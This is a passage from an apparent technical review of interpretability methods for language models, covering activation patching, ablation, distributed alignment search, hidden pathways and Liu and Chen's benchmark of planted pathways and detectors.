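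Choose a source at the right-hand edge of the disc, a distance *r* from the centre, and a target at the top edge, also a distance *r* from the centre. The patched state is *r* to the right of the centre and *r* above it, so its distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

and it lies outside the disc.

The proof shows only that some swaps leave the natural region. If a researcher picks both states uniformly at random from the disc, about 9% of swaps land outside it. If the natural states instead form a thin ring, almost every swap lands outside the ring.

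Swaps can leave any convex region except a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes (an axis-aligned hyperrectangle). A convex region is one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If no swap ever leaves a region, then swapping in values one at a time can produce any combination of the coordinate values found there, so the region must contain every such combination. In a convex region, the values of each coordinate form an unbroken interval, and all combinations of values from those intervals make a box. Swaps also can't leave some non-convex regions, such as the four corners of a square whose sides are parallel to the axes.

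If the region of natural activations were a box, the value of one coordinate would place no limit on the others. Activations in a trained network are usually correlated, so the region is unlikely to be a box. The same argument applies to resample ablation if we treat each component's output as a block of coordinates. Resampling one component is certain to keep the state in the natural region only if each of that component's natural outputs can occur alongside every natural combination of the other components' outputs.

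### Three interventions in language models

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three methods that researchers use on real language models.

Mean-difference patching moves a state from one condition to another by adding the difference between the two conditions' average activations:

$$\hat{h} = h + (\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

Patching adds the same shift to every state, so the shifted states keep the spread of condition B even if condition A's states are spread differently. Suppose an activation is 0 or 2 in condition B and 10 or 11 in condition A. Patching adds the difference in means, 9.5, which produces 9.5 and 11.5, neither of which occurs in condition A. Grant and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to replicate an experiment by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt on how a model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity. Grant and colleagues took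 states from 100 contexts at four token positions in every layer.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that describes an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder *E* converts the activation *h* into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its linear decoder *D* rebuilds the activation from the list:

$$h' = D(E(h))$$

Researchers use these features to interpret activations, and they can replace *h* with *h*′ to see whether the model still works. *h*′ is supposed to match *h*, but the reconstruction is imperfect. Grant and colleagues compared 2,000 reconstructed states from layer 25 of the same Llama model with 2,000 natural ones.

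Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the directions in activation space that carry a chosen variable, such as the result of an intermediate step in a calculation. It learns an invertible matrix *W* that re-expresses each activation in new coordinates, then swaps only the coordinates assigned to that variable:

$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\big((I - S)\,W h^{\text{target}} + S\,W h^{\text{source}}\big)$$

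*S* is a diagonal matrix with ones for the swapped coordinates and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the new coordinates are the sum and difference of two activations. The target (3, 1) becomes (4, 2), and the source (5, 1) becomes (6, 4). Swapping only the sum gives (6, 2), which converts back to activations of (4, 2). Training adjusts *W*, while the model's weights stay fixed, until the model gives the answer that would be correct if the variable had the source's value. This objective does not favour natural states. Grant and colleagues tested 1,000 patched states from a variant called Boundless DAS in a seven-billion-parameter model.

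For all three methods, the earth mover's distance between intervened and natural states exceeded the distance between two sets of natural states. The methods can't be ranked by these distances because the experiments used different tasks and layers. For mean-difference patching, the layer with the smallest earth mover's distance didn't always look the most natural in two-dimensional plots of the states.

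An intervention can produce the intended behaviour while putting the model in an unnatural state. In a small artificial classifier, ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS) produced the intended answer 99.7% of the time, with an earth mover's distance of 0.032 between intervened and natural states along the relevant dimensions. A different training loss, which rewards closeness to natural states but adds no new information about the task, achieved slightly higher accuracy with a distance of 0.007. Much of the original divergence was therefore unnecessary for controlling the classifier's answers.

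### Zero ablation and weight masks

None of these interventions is a zero ablation or a weight mask, so their results don't tell us how far those ablations push a model from its natural states. Nadaf calls zero ablation out-of-distribution "by construction" but doesn't measure the departure, and the description is too general. For one component's output, the Mahalanobis distance of zero is

$$D(0) = \sqrt{\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu}$$

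which depends on how large the component's mean is relative to its variation. For a component that outputs 4 or 6, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, so zero lies 5 standard deviations away. If a component's outputs average zero, zero ablation is the same as mean ablation. Massive activations are the opposite extreme, since they are huge but nearly constant.

This calculation covers only the component's own output, not the whole residual stream that later layers receive. Roll and colleagues measured how far lesions move the stream from its value in the intact model, but not how far the result lies from the range of natural states. A direct test would compare an ablated model's streams with a sample of natural streams from the same layer, using other natural streams to set the limits of the natural range.

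### Small departures in GPT-2

Distance matters only if later layers respond to it. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) tested this by rotating the residual stream vector of GPT-2 small towards a random direction, near the start of the network, while keeping its length constant. He did this only at the last position of ten-token passages of web text, and used KL divergence to measure the change in the model's prediction.

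When the rotation started from a real activation, the prediction barely changed until about 40°, by which point the vector had moved a distance of about 68% of its length. The prediction changed immediately when the rotation started from a random vector. Heimersheim calls the flat region around a real activation a plateau.

The random vectors came from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Their Mahalanobis distances should therefore be typical of natural states, yet GPT-2 responded to them differently than to real activations. This is good evidence that a state can pass a Mahalanobis test and still be unlike the model's natural states.

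Heimersheim proposes error correction as the explanation. Many researchers think that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere slightly with one another, so a model would benefit from ignoring small disturbances. A random disturbance is spread over thousands of features and might be too small in each one to matter. He acknowledges that the result may have a simpler explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely away from its usual activations.

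In a second experiment, rotating an activation towards another real activation changed the prediction sooner than rotating it towards a random vector. Heimersheim became less confident in this result after later work suggested that the choice of random baseline might explain much of the difference. The plateau suggests that a model can tolerate some departures, but the tests cover only one early layer of one small model. Ablation also differs from a random disturbance because it removes a direction in which a component writes, and later layers may be especially sensitive to that direction.

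Larger disturbances can change how a model processes a prompt. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, described earlier, adding Gaussian noise to a name made the copying heads split their attention between the two names, whereas substituting another name left their attention clearly favouring one. Grant and colleagues cite this as indirect evidence of divergence. But split attention would also be expected when noise hides which name the prompt repeats, so it alone doesn't establish that the state was unnatural.

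### Models that recognise dropout and noise

A model's answers can also show whether a disturbance to its activations is detectable. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, using four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They applied either dropout, with its usual rescaling, or Gaussian noise to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in every layer, at each token of a chosen sentence. According to the models' technical reports, training had included neither.

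In the location test, the researchers gave the model a prompt containing two sentences, disturbed one of them, and asked which one they had disturbed. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all four models reached about 80% accuracy or more, and both Qwen models reached 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers used at least 1,000 prompts for each measurement and took the model's most probable next token as its answer.

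A model might score well on this test by choosing the disturbed sentence regardless of the question. As a control, the researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked an easy question about their content, such as which was about animals. The table gives the strength at which location accuracy first differed from chance and the strength at which accuracy on the easy questions first fell below 95%.

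| Strength of the disturbance | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout rate: detected | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Dropout rate: comprehension impaired | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Noise standard deviation: detected | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Noise standard deviation: comprehension impaired | 0.011 | 0.66 | 0.105 | 0.24 |

Between these limits, the models answered the easy questions well, so they weren't choosing the disturbed sentence indiscriminately. This control is weak for noise in Llama, where the two limits almost coincide, but for dropout the gap is wide in every model. Normal performance on an easy task is therefore poor evidence that a model's internal states are undisturbed.

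Telling the two disturbances apart was much harder. When Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed a single sentence and asked models whether the disturbance was dropout or noise, only Qwen3 32B improved steadily as the disturbance grew stronger. It was strongly biased towards answering "dropout". At the highest strengths, it was right on 99.2% of dropout trials but only 15.5% of noise trials, an average of 57%, compared with 50% at the lowest strengths. With the labels "masking" and "jitter", the model started from a more balanced baseline and correctly identified noise in up to 89.6% of trials. Unrelated labels such as "X" and "Y" didn't produce the same pattern.

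The researchers then gave the models labelled examples in the prompt. With nine pairs of examples, Qwen3 32B averaged just over 70% accuracy, and Qwen3 14B did about as well. Llama and OLMo stayed only slightly above chance. OLMo's accuracy reached 75% when dropout was strong and noise was weak, but fell to 25% when noise was strong and dropout was weak, which suggests that it had learned to call the stronger disturbance "dropout". Qwen3 32B usually learned better from correct labels than from swapped ones, by up to 21 percentage points after one pair of examples. This supports the view that it connects the disturbances with the meanings of the words, but the evidence comes from one model, and the researchers don't know where in the network the signal arises.

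The study doesn't measure distance from natural states. Its dropout also differs from a random weight mask because it draws new zeros for each token and layer, whereas a weight mask damages the same connections at every token. In the location test, the model could also compare the disturbed sentence with an intact one. A model with masked weights has no intact sentence for comparison, because it processes the whole prompt, including the question about the damage, through the damaged matrix.

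## When an unnatural state produces a misleading result

An intervention can push a model into a state that ordinary text never produces and still support a sound conclusion. It can also produce the answer a researcher predicted for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works. Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural states harmless if the conclusion still holds and pernicious if it doesn't. The size of the departure isn't enough to tell which kind it is, because the outcome depends on how later layers respond.

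### Departures that later layers ignore

The null space of a weight matrix *W* is the set of vectors *v* for which *Wv* is zero. Adding such a vector to an activation *h* has no effect on the matrix's output:

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

Suppose a later unit adds two activations together and nothing else in the network uses them. Changing the pair from (1, 1) to (4, −2) leaves the sum at 2, so the output stays the same however unusual the new pair is. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later computation ψ, which may be the whole rest of the network. Its behavioural null space, for a set of states *X*, is

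$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}$$

A change may also have no effect on the output of later layers even when no single matrix removes it. Suppose one activation is 5 when a second activation is high and 1 when the second is low, and later layers use only the sign of the first. Replacing the 5 with 1 while the second activation stays high creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but the sign is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

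Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. In the example of the sum, the change from (1, 1) to (4, −2) is harmless to a claim about the sum but misleading about what each activation contributes. A researcher might make such a change to confirm that it doesn't affect the model's output. The same departure can invalidate a claim about how the model normally computes an answer without invalidating a claim that some vector is enough to control that answer. Grant and colleagues therefore argue that no list of harmless departures can be valid for every claim.

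### A hidden pathway in a three-unit network

A hidden pathway is a computation that is silent on natural states but becomes active, and affects the output, under an intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate it with a small network in which four activations feed three units:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\ u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) \\ u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

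ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average class-A state minus the average class-B state is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5], and mean-difference patching adds this vector to each class-B state.

| State | Activations | Units | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |
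| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | A |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | B |
| B1 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | A |
| B2 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |

The patch turns both class-B states into class A, which misleadingly suggests that it has found what distinguishes the classes. Only B1 demonstrates a hidden pathway, because it changes class through *u*<sub>3</sub>, which is inactive in all four natural states. B2 changes class through *u*<sub>1</sub>, which is also active in A1. Even so, B2 doesn't become an ordinary class-A state. Its *u*<sub>1</sub> is positive only because *h*<sub>4</sub> is still 0.5, and *h*<sub>4</sub> is zero in both natural class-A states.

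As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched state to the nearest point on the line between A1 and A2. The moved state no longer counts as class A, and they conclude that the departure from natural states caused the original effect. This check is weaker than it looks, because both patched states land on class A's own average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which is the only point on the line that scores zero. The average would therefore not count as class A even without any patching. The activity of *u*<sub>3</sub> is better evidence about B1.

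### Dormant changes

A patched state can pass every test a researcher runs and still misbehave in another context. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. To illustrate it, they add a third class to the network, together with a number *c* that stands for the context. The three classes now score

$$A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad B = 0.25, \qquad C = u_3 + c - 1$$

and the highest score wins, with ties going to the earlier letter. For the patched B1, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores *c* − 0.5, so the network answers A until *c* exceeds 0.75. For the natural state A1, A and B also score 0.25, but C scores only *c* − 1, so the network answers A until *c* exceeds 1.25. An experiment in which *c* never exceeds 0.75 would find that the two states always get the same answer. At *c* = 1, the natural state gives A and the patched state gives C.

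No one can test every context. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report any departure outside the null space and repeat their interventions in varied contexts.

### The dispute over subspace patching

The best-known example of a hidden pathway predates this terminology. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined patches that change an activation along a single direction. For a direction *v* of length 1, such a patch gives

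$$\hat{h} = h + (v \cdot h^{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input *x*. Its hidden activations are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 2*h*<sub>2</sub> + *h*<sub>3</sub>, so the input reaches the output only through *h*<sub>3</sub>. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5, even though *h*<sub>3</sub> is still 1.

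The direction combines two activations: *h*<sub>1</sub>, which varies between inputs but doesn't affect the output, and *h*<sub>2</sub>, which affects the output but is always zero on natural inputs. Patching along their sum uses the difference in *h*<sub>1</sub> between inputs to set *h*<sub>2</sub> to a value it never has naturally. Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion because the patch succeeds without locating the activation the network uses.

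They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Heads in the eighth and ninth layers signal which of the two names comes first, and the name movers use this signal to attend to the correct name. The researchers used DAS to learn a direction for name order at two places between these groups of heads. One was in the neurons of the ninth layer's feed-forward block, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the other was in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the correct name's lead each patch removed on average, where 100% would leave the two names level.

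| What the patch replaced | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The ignored part of a direction is the part in the null space of the next weights. The down matrix turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the neuron dimensions don't affect its output. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so Makelov and colleagues instead used the directions that the name movers' query matrices ignore. When they patched the neurons, most of the effect depended on the ignored part, and replacing all the neuron values had almost no effect. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward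 block's weights with random ones, so a patch can succeed even if the block has learned nothing.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary partly along directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful description of those activations will often include an ignored part. The small network can also be described as computing *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are artificial in that network, because rotating its hidden coordinates gives the illusory direction the role of *h*<sub>3</sub>. But they argue that a similar redescription of a real transformer would have to mix activations from different components.

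Grant and colleagues give a related example in which two activations, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, normally cancel. The output is *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> + ½(*h*<sub>3</sub> + *h*<sub>4</sub>), so the natural states (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, −1, −1) give outputs of 1 and −1. Copying only *h*<sub>2</sub> from the second state into the first also changes the output to −1, even though *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> have no net effect on the output in natural states. They consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

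Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the ignored part would wrongly discredit *h*<sub>3</sub>, the direction the small network uses. The part of (0, 0, 1) that the output weights can detect is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shortened vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect. But Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss of effect larger, which this arithmetic contradicts. The illusory direction also gives 5 at unit length, because with a single output number the detectable part of every direction is the same after rescaling. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works.

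The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. The patch in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the lead without changing any answer. But GPT-2's average lead on this task is 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that lead lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a considerable effect for one direction in one block.

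Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although patching the whole feed-forward activation had a negligible effect. They connected this with an earlier finding that editing a layer's weights can change a fact even if the layer doesn't seem to store it. But Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to produce the source prompt's answer and would probably not work for other facts. The experiment does show that a patch can change the model's answer without showing where the fact is stored. It is weaker evidence about directions that researchers learn from many examples and test on new ones.

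The two groups agree about most of the facts of the original case. Wu and colleagues reproduced the results, with patching changing 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block, and concluded that the block carries hardly any information about name order. They also expect cases like the feed-forward one to be common. Makelov and colleagues present the residual-stream direction as a success for DAS. Atticus Geiger, an author of the reply, is also listed as a co-author of the criticised paper's 2024 conference version in the references of *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). The remaining disagreement is largely about what the feed-forward patch shows. It reveals something the network can do, but it would be misleading as evidence that GPT-2 normally represents name order in that block.

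Comparing the result with that of patching the whole activation helps expose such cases but isn't decisive. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that the illusory direction in the small network has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole hidden state. The residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, has a larger effect than replacing the whole stream.

Another safeguard is to avoid choosing directions for their effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces whose values are nearly independent of one another, and patches them only in the residual stream. If the subspaces were fully independent, swapping their values would always produce a natural state, but in practice the method only reduces their dependence.

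### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

Methods for detecting interventions that succeed through a hidden pathway are hard to test in a real network, because nobody knows in advance which interventions those are. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this by adding such pathways to four trained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used two tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

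Each planted unit responds to the input of a feed-forward block later than the intervention, at the last token:

$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde{x} - b), \qquad b = \max_{x \in \mathcal{D}} (u \cdot \tilde{x}) + \delta$$

Here *x̃* is the block's normalised input, *u* is a chosen direction, 𝒟 is the set of test prompts and δ is a small margin. If the input's largest value along *u* on any test prompt is 4 and the margin is 0.2, the unit stays inactive until the value exceeds 4.2. The model's answers to the test prompts therefore stay the same, but an intervention can push the value past 4.2 and activate the unit.

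Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time. Half respond to directions in which natural inputs vary a lot, so an intervention can trigger them by overshooting. The other half respond to directions in which natural inputs barely vary. There are four versions, which differ in how the units affect the answer:

- new units that write directly to the residual stream
- an extra input to one existing neuron
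- an extra input spread over 64 neurons
- an extra input spread over 128 neurons, with each neuron limited to its natural range

In the first three versions, at least one unit takes a value outside its natural range. In the last, only the combination of values is unnatural.

The researchers labelled each intervention by running it once with the planted pathways on and once with them off. An intervention counts as a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer only when the pathways are on. The study covered 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions, including patches of the whole residual stream at one token, mean-difference patches and several forms of DAS.

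### How well the detectors worked

The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes score 3 and 1, and two genuine ones score 2 and 0. The wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the detector tends to rank the cases the wrong way round.

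Distances at the site of the intervention were poor at identifying which successes came from the wrong mechanism. On the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance and the local principal-component residual scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, whereas changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. When they included failed interventions and asked which decisions the pathways dominated, nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.53 to 0.84, so it gives some indication of whether an intervention triggers a pathway.

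Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, works downstream of the intervention. The main version has three steps:

1. Run the intact model on natural prompts. For each possible answer, record the range that contains the middle 99.8% of each later feed-forward neuron's values at the last token.
2. Repeat the intervention, but clamp those neurons to the range for the answer it produced. A value above the range becomes the upper limit, and a value below it becomes the lower limit. The clamping proceeds layer by layer, so each layer receives the effects of earlier clamps.
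3. Measure how much of the answer's lead disappears:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{typical natural lead}}$$

LD is the logit difference between the two answers after the intervention, and the typical lead is the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts. If clamping reduces the logit difference from 4 to 1 and the typical lead is 3, the score is 1. A harmless change in the null space scores zero because it never reaches the later neurons. In a small artificial network, the distance measures wrongly flagged 93–100% of these harmless changes when their thresholds were set to catch 90% of pernicious cases.

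Clamping can't detect a pathway whose neurons all stay within range. It leaves a mismatched pair such as (1, −1) unchanged because each value is normal on its own. Liu and Chen therefore tried a version that first projects each layer's activations onto the local directions in which similar natural activations vary. The table gives each detector's AUROC among successful interventions, averaged over configurations. Entries for in-range pathways give the gender task first and the verb task second.

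| Model | Nearest-neighbour distance, gender task | Clamping, out-of-range pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Local projection and clamping, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.54, 0.94 | 0.57, 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.93 | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.59, 0.65 | 0.73, 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.96 | 0.39, 0.63 | 0.48, 0.85 |

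The scores of 0.82 to 1.00 on out-of-range pathways partly result from the test's design. New planted units are always zero on natural prompts, so clamping switches them off, which is almost the same operation that defines the correct label. Liu and Chen therefore treat these results as a sanity check. The in-range pathways are the real test, and clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on them in the three larger models. Local projection helped in most cases but not on Qwen's gender task, where no detector was reliable.

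The averages also make individual results look more stable than they are. For GPT-2 on the gender task, clamping scored 0.83 to 0.87 on out-of-range pathways when Liu and Chen averaged over configurations, but 0.68 to 0.77 when they pooled the interventions. Rerunning one configuration on a different graphics processor reduced the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and lowered the clamping score from 0.86 to 0.76.

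Other detectors were inconsistent. Scores for Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 across models, tasks and pathways. A procedure from Grant and colleagues isolates the unnatural part of an intervened state, adds it to other natural states and checks whether their outputs change. Its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

These results are also evidence against the automatic labels in Nadaf's library. The library flags patches by their Mahalanobis distance, then labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two answers, and harmless if the effect is smaller. Because the default distance threshold flags nearly every state in a large model, the library labels almost any patch with a substantial effect as pernicious, including the genuine successes. A better distance threshold would remove many false alarms, but the AUROC values, which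 don't depend on the threshold, show that Mahalanobis distance often ranks the successes poorly.

### Searches that find hidden pathways

DAS is trained only to produce the intended answer, so it can learn to use a hidden pathway if that is the easiest route. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that contained out-of-range pathways. On the gender task, the pathways supplied more than half of the answer's lead in 81–100% of successes in every model. On the verb task, they did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that DAS has found the model's own mechanism.

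They also tried a restricted search, which couldn't use the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which natural states vary most. On the gender task, it still succeeded on 8–26% of examples when out-of-range pathways were present. Most of those successes depended on the pathways, and in GPT-2 and Qwen nearly all did.

An experiment in GPT-2 added a training penalty for later feed-forward activations that lie far from natural ones. For ordinary DAS on the gender task, the penalty reduced the share of successes that depended mainly on out-of-range pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But a penalty can steer the search towards a natural mechanism only if the search is allowed to use one. With the penalty, the restricted search succeeded less often, and 92–100% of its remaining successes still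 depended on out-of-range pathways.

### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspect if clamping removed more than a typical natural lead. For ordinary patches and unrestricted DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen. In Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search often succeeded when it excluded only one or a few main directions. When it excluded one, none of its 2,232 successes were suspect, so the useful signal probably extends beyond the excluded direction.

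Qwen was the exception, with about 30% of the restricted search's successes suspect on the verb task when one or four main directions were excluded (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), and 12–14% on the gender task. All the suspect cases came from interventions at the last token that pushed neurons active on natural prompts out of range. These cases aren't confirmed, because no one knows the correct labels in an unmodified model. Clamping can also distort the measured loss by causing later layers to compensate, as in self-repair.

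The low rates elsewhere don't rule out hidden pathways. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was out of range, but at most 2.6% when it was in range. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at another position. In the two largest models, the researchers checked only every other one of the later layers.

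If distance fails to identify a planted pathway, researchers shouldn't rely on it to find unknown ones. Success on planted pathways is less informative, because natural ones may look different and the benchmark doesn't measure how common they are. Liu and Chen set thresholds just beyond the range of the test prompts and made the pathways strong. In the out-of-range versions, an overshoot of one natural standard deviation shifts the logit difference by about 3. Half of the pathways also push the model towards an answer that fits their trigger, or towards a random answer if the trigger carries no information about the answer. These choices may make hidden pathways easier for a search to exploit. The study is a preprint from September 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it.

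### Plain ablation

The benchmark included no zero ablations, mean ablations or weight masks, but the three-unit network shows that zeroing can also activate a hidden pathway. The activation *h*<sub>3</sub> is 1 in all four natural states, so it carries no information about the class. Setting it to zero makes *u*<sub>3</sub> active on both class-A states, which raises their scores from 0.25 and 0.5 to 1.25 and 1.5. Class-B states still score zero. Accuracy doesn't change, but a measure based on the score would make *h*<sub>3</sub> look very important for recognising class A. Mean ablation would leave *h*<sub>3</sub> at 1 and have no effect.

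The benchmark's percentages are shares of interventions that produced a chosen answer, so they don't carry over to such ablations, which usually have no chosen answer. A hidden pathway could make a component look more important by adding to the damage, or less important by restoring the original output. Ordinary zero and mean ablations and random masks also involve no search, so unlike DAS, they don't tend to find hidden pathways. Optimal ablation does involve a search, so its fitted constant might exploit a hidden pathway.

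The low rates in unmodified models don't imply low rates under weight masks either. Most of those interventions changed the residual stream at one token and inserted natural values or moved existing values towards them. A mask damages the computation at every token and can disturb many later layers at once. A researcher could test for out-of-range activity by clamping the later neurons of an ablated model to their natural ranges at every position. If much of the damage disappeared, out-of-range activity probably contributed to it. If the damage remained, the cause could be lost information, an unnatural combination of in-range values or a change in attention.

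## Methods that keep ablated states close to training

A researcher who suspects that an ablation puts the model in unfamiliar states can adjust the intervention, train the model beforehand with components randomly removed, or retrain it after the ablation. Adjusting the intervention doesn't change the model's weights, so the result still applies to the original model. Either kind of training produces a different model, and findings about that model may not hold for the original.

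### Training an intervention to land near natural states

Optimal and resample ablation adjust the intervention by choosing a better replacement value. The counterfactual latent loss, which Satchel Grant introduced in 2025, makes a similar adjustment to distributed alignment search (DAS). It adds a penalty to the usual DAS objective for distance from a target built from natural states.

Suppose a patch should change the city in an activation from Rome to Paris and leave the language as English. The researcher collects natural activations from *m* English prompts about Paris and averages them:

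$$h_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h^{(x_i)}$$

The loss then compares the patched state *ĥ* with this average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h} \cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert \hat{h}\rVert\, \lVert h_{\text{CL}}\rVert}$$

The first term grows with the distance between the two vectors, and the second lowers the loss when they point in similar directions. If the patched state is (3, 4) and the target is (4, 3), the squared distance is 2 and the cosine similarity is 0.96, so the loss is 2/2 − 0.96/2 = 0.52. A perfect match gives −0.5, the lowest possible value. The researcher multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary DAS loss.

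Grant and colleagues tried this with Boundless DAS in a seven-billion-parameter model. Giving the new loss a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance between patched and natural states without reducing accuracy. Because the task involved continuous quantities, few prompts in the existing dataset had the exact values needed for a target, so the researchers had to generate a matching prompt for each intervention.

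They also made a version that compares only the directions DAS has assigned to each variable and doesn't use the model's answers. They tested it on an artificial classifier with ten classes, arranged in a two-by-five grid and surrounded by 16 dimensions of noise. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, the distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. The tests included classes left out of DAS training.

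A harder test used one cluster of four closely spaced classes and another of four widely spaced ones, each with its own classifier. Directions learned on one cluster worked better on the other when trained with the new loss. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the other cluster was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in distance, and distance accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy. But the runs used three different combinations of losses, so other effects of the losses may explain part of this relationship.

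The target is an average, so it may not be a natural state itself, just like the value used in mean ablation. Grant and colleagues also stress that a smaller distance reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out. Liu and Chen's penalty on unnatural activations in later layers addresses these pathways more directly, but some successes still depended on planted pathways.

The main drawback is that the researcher must already have a hypothesis about which variables the model tracks, and must find natural examples of every combination the patches will create. This makes the method hard to apply to a plain ablation, which has no intended new value. The closest equivalent would be to average activations over prompts that lack the relevant information, such as English sentences that don't name a city.

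### Moving an ablated state back towards natural ones

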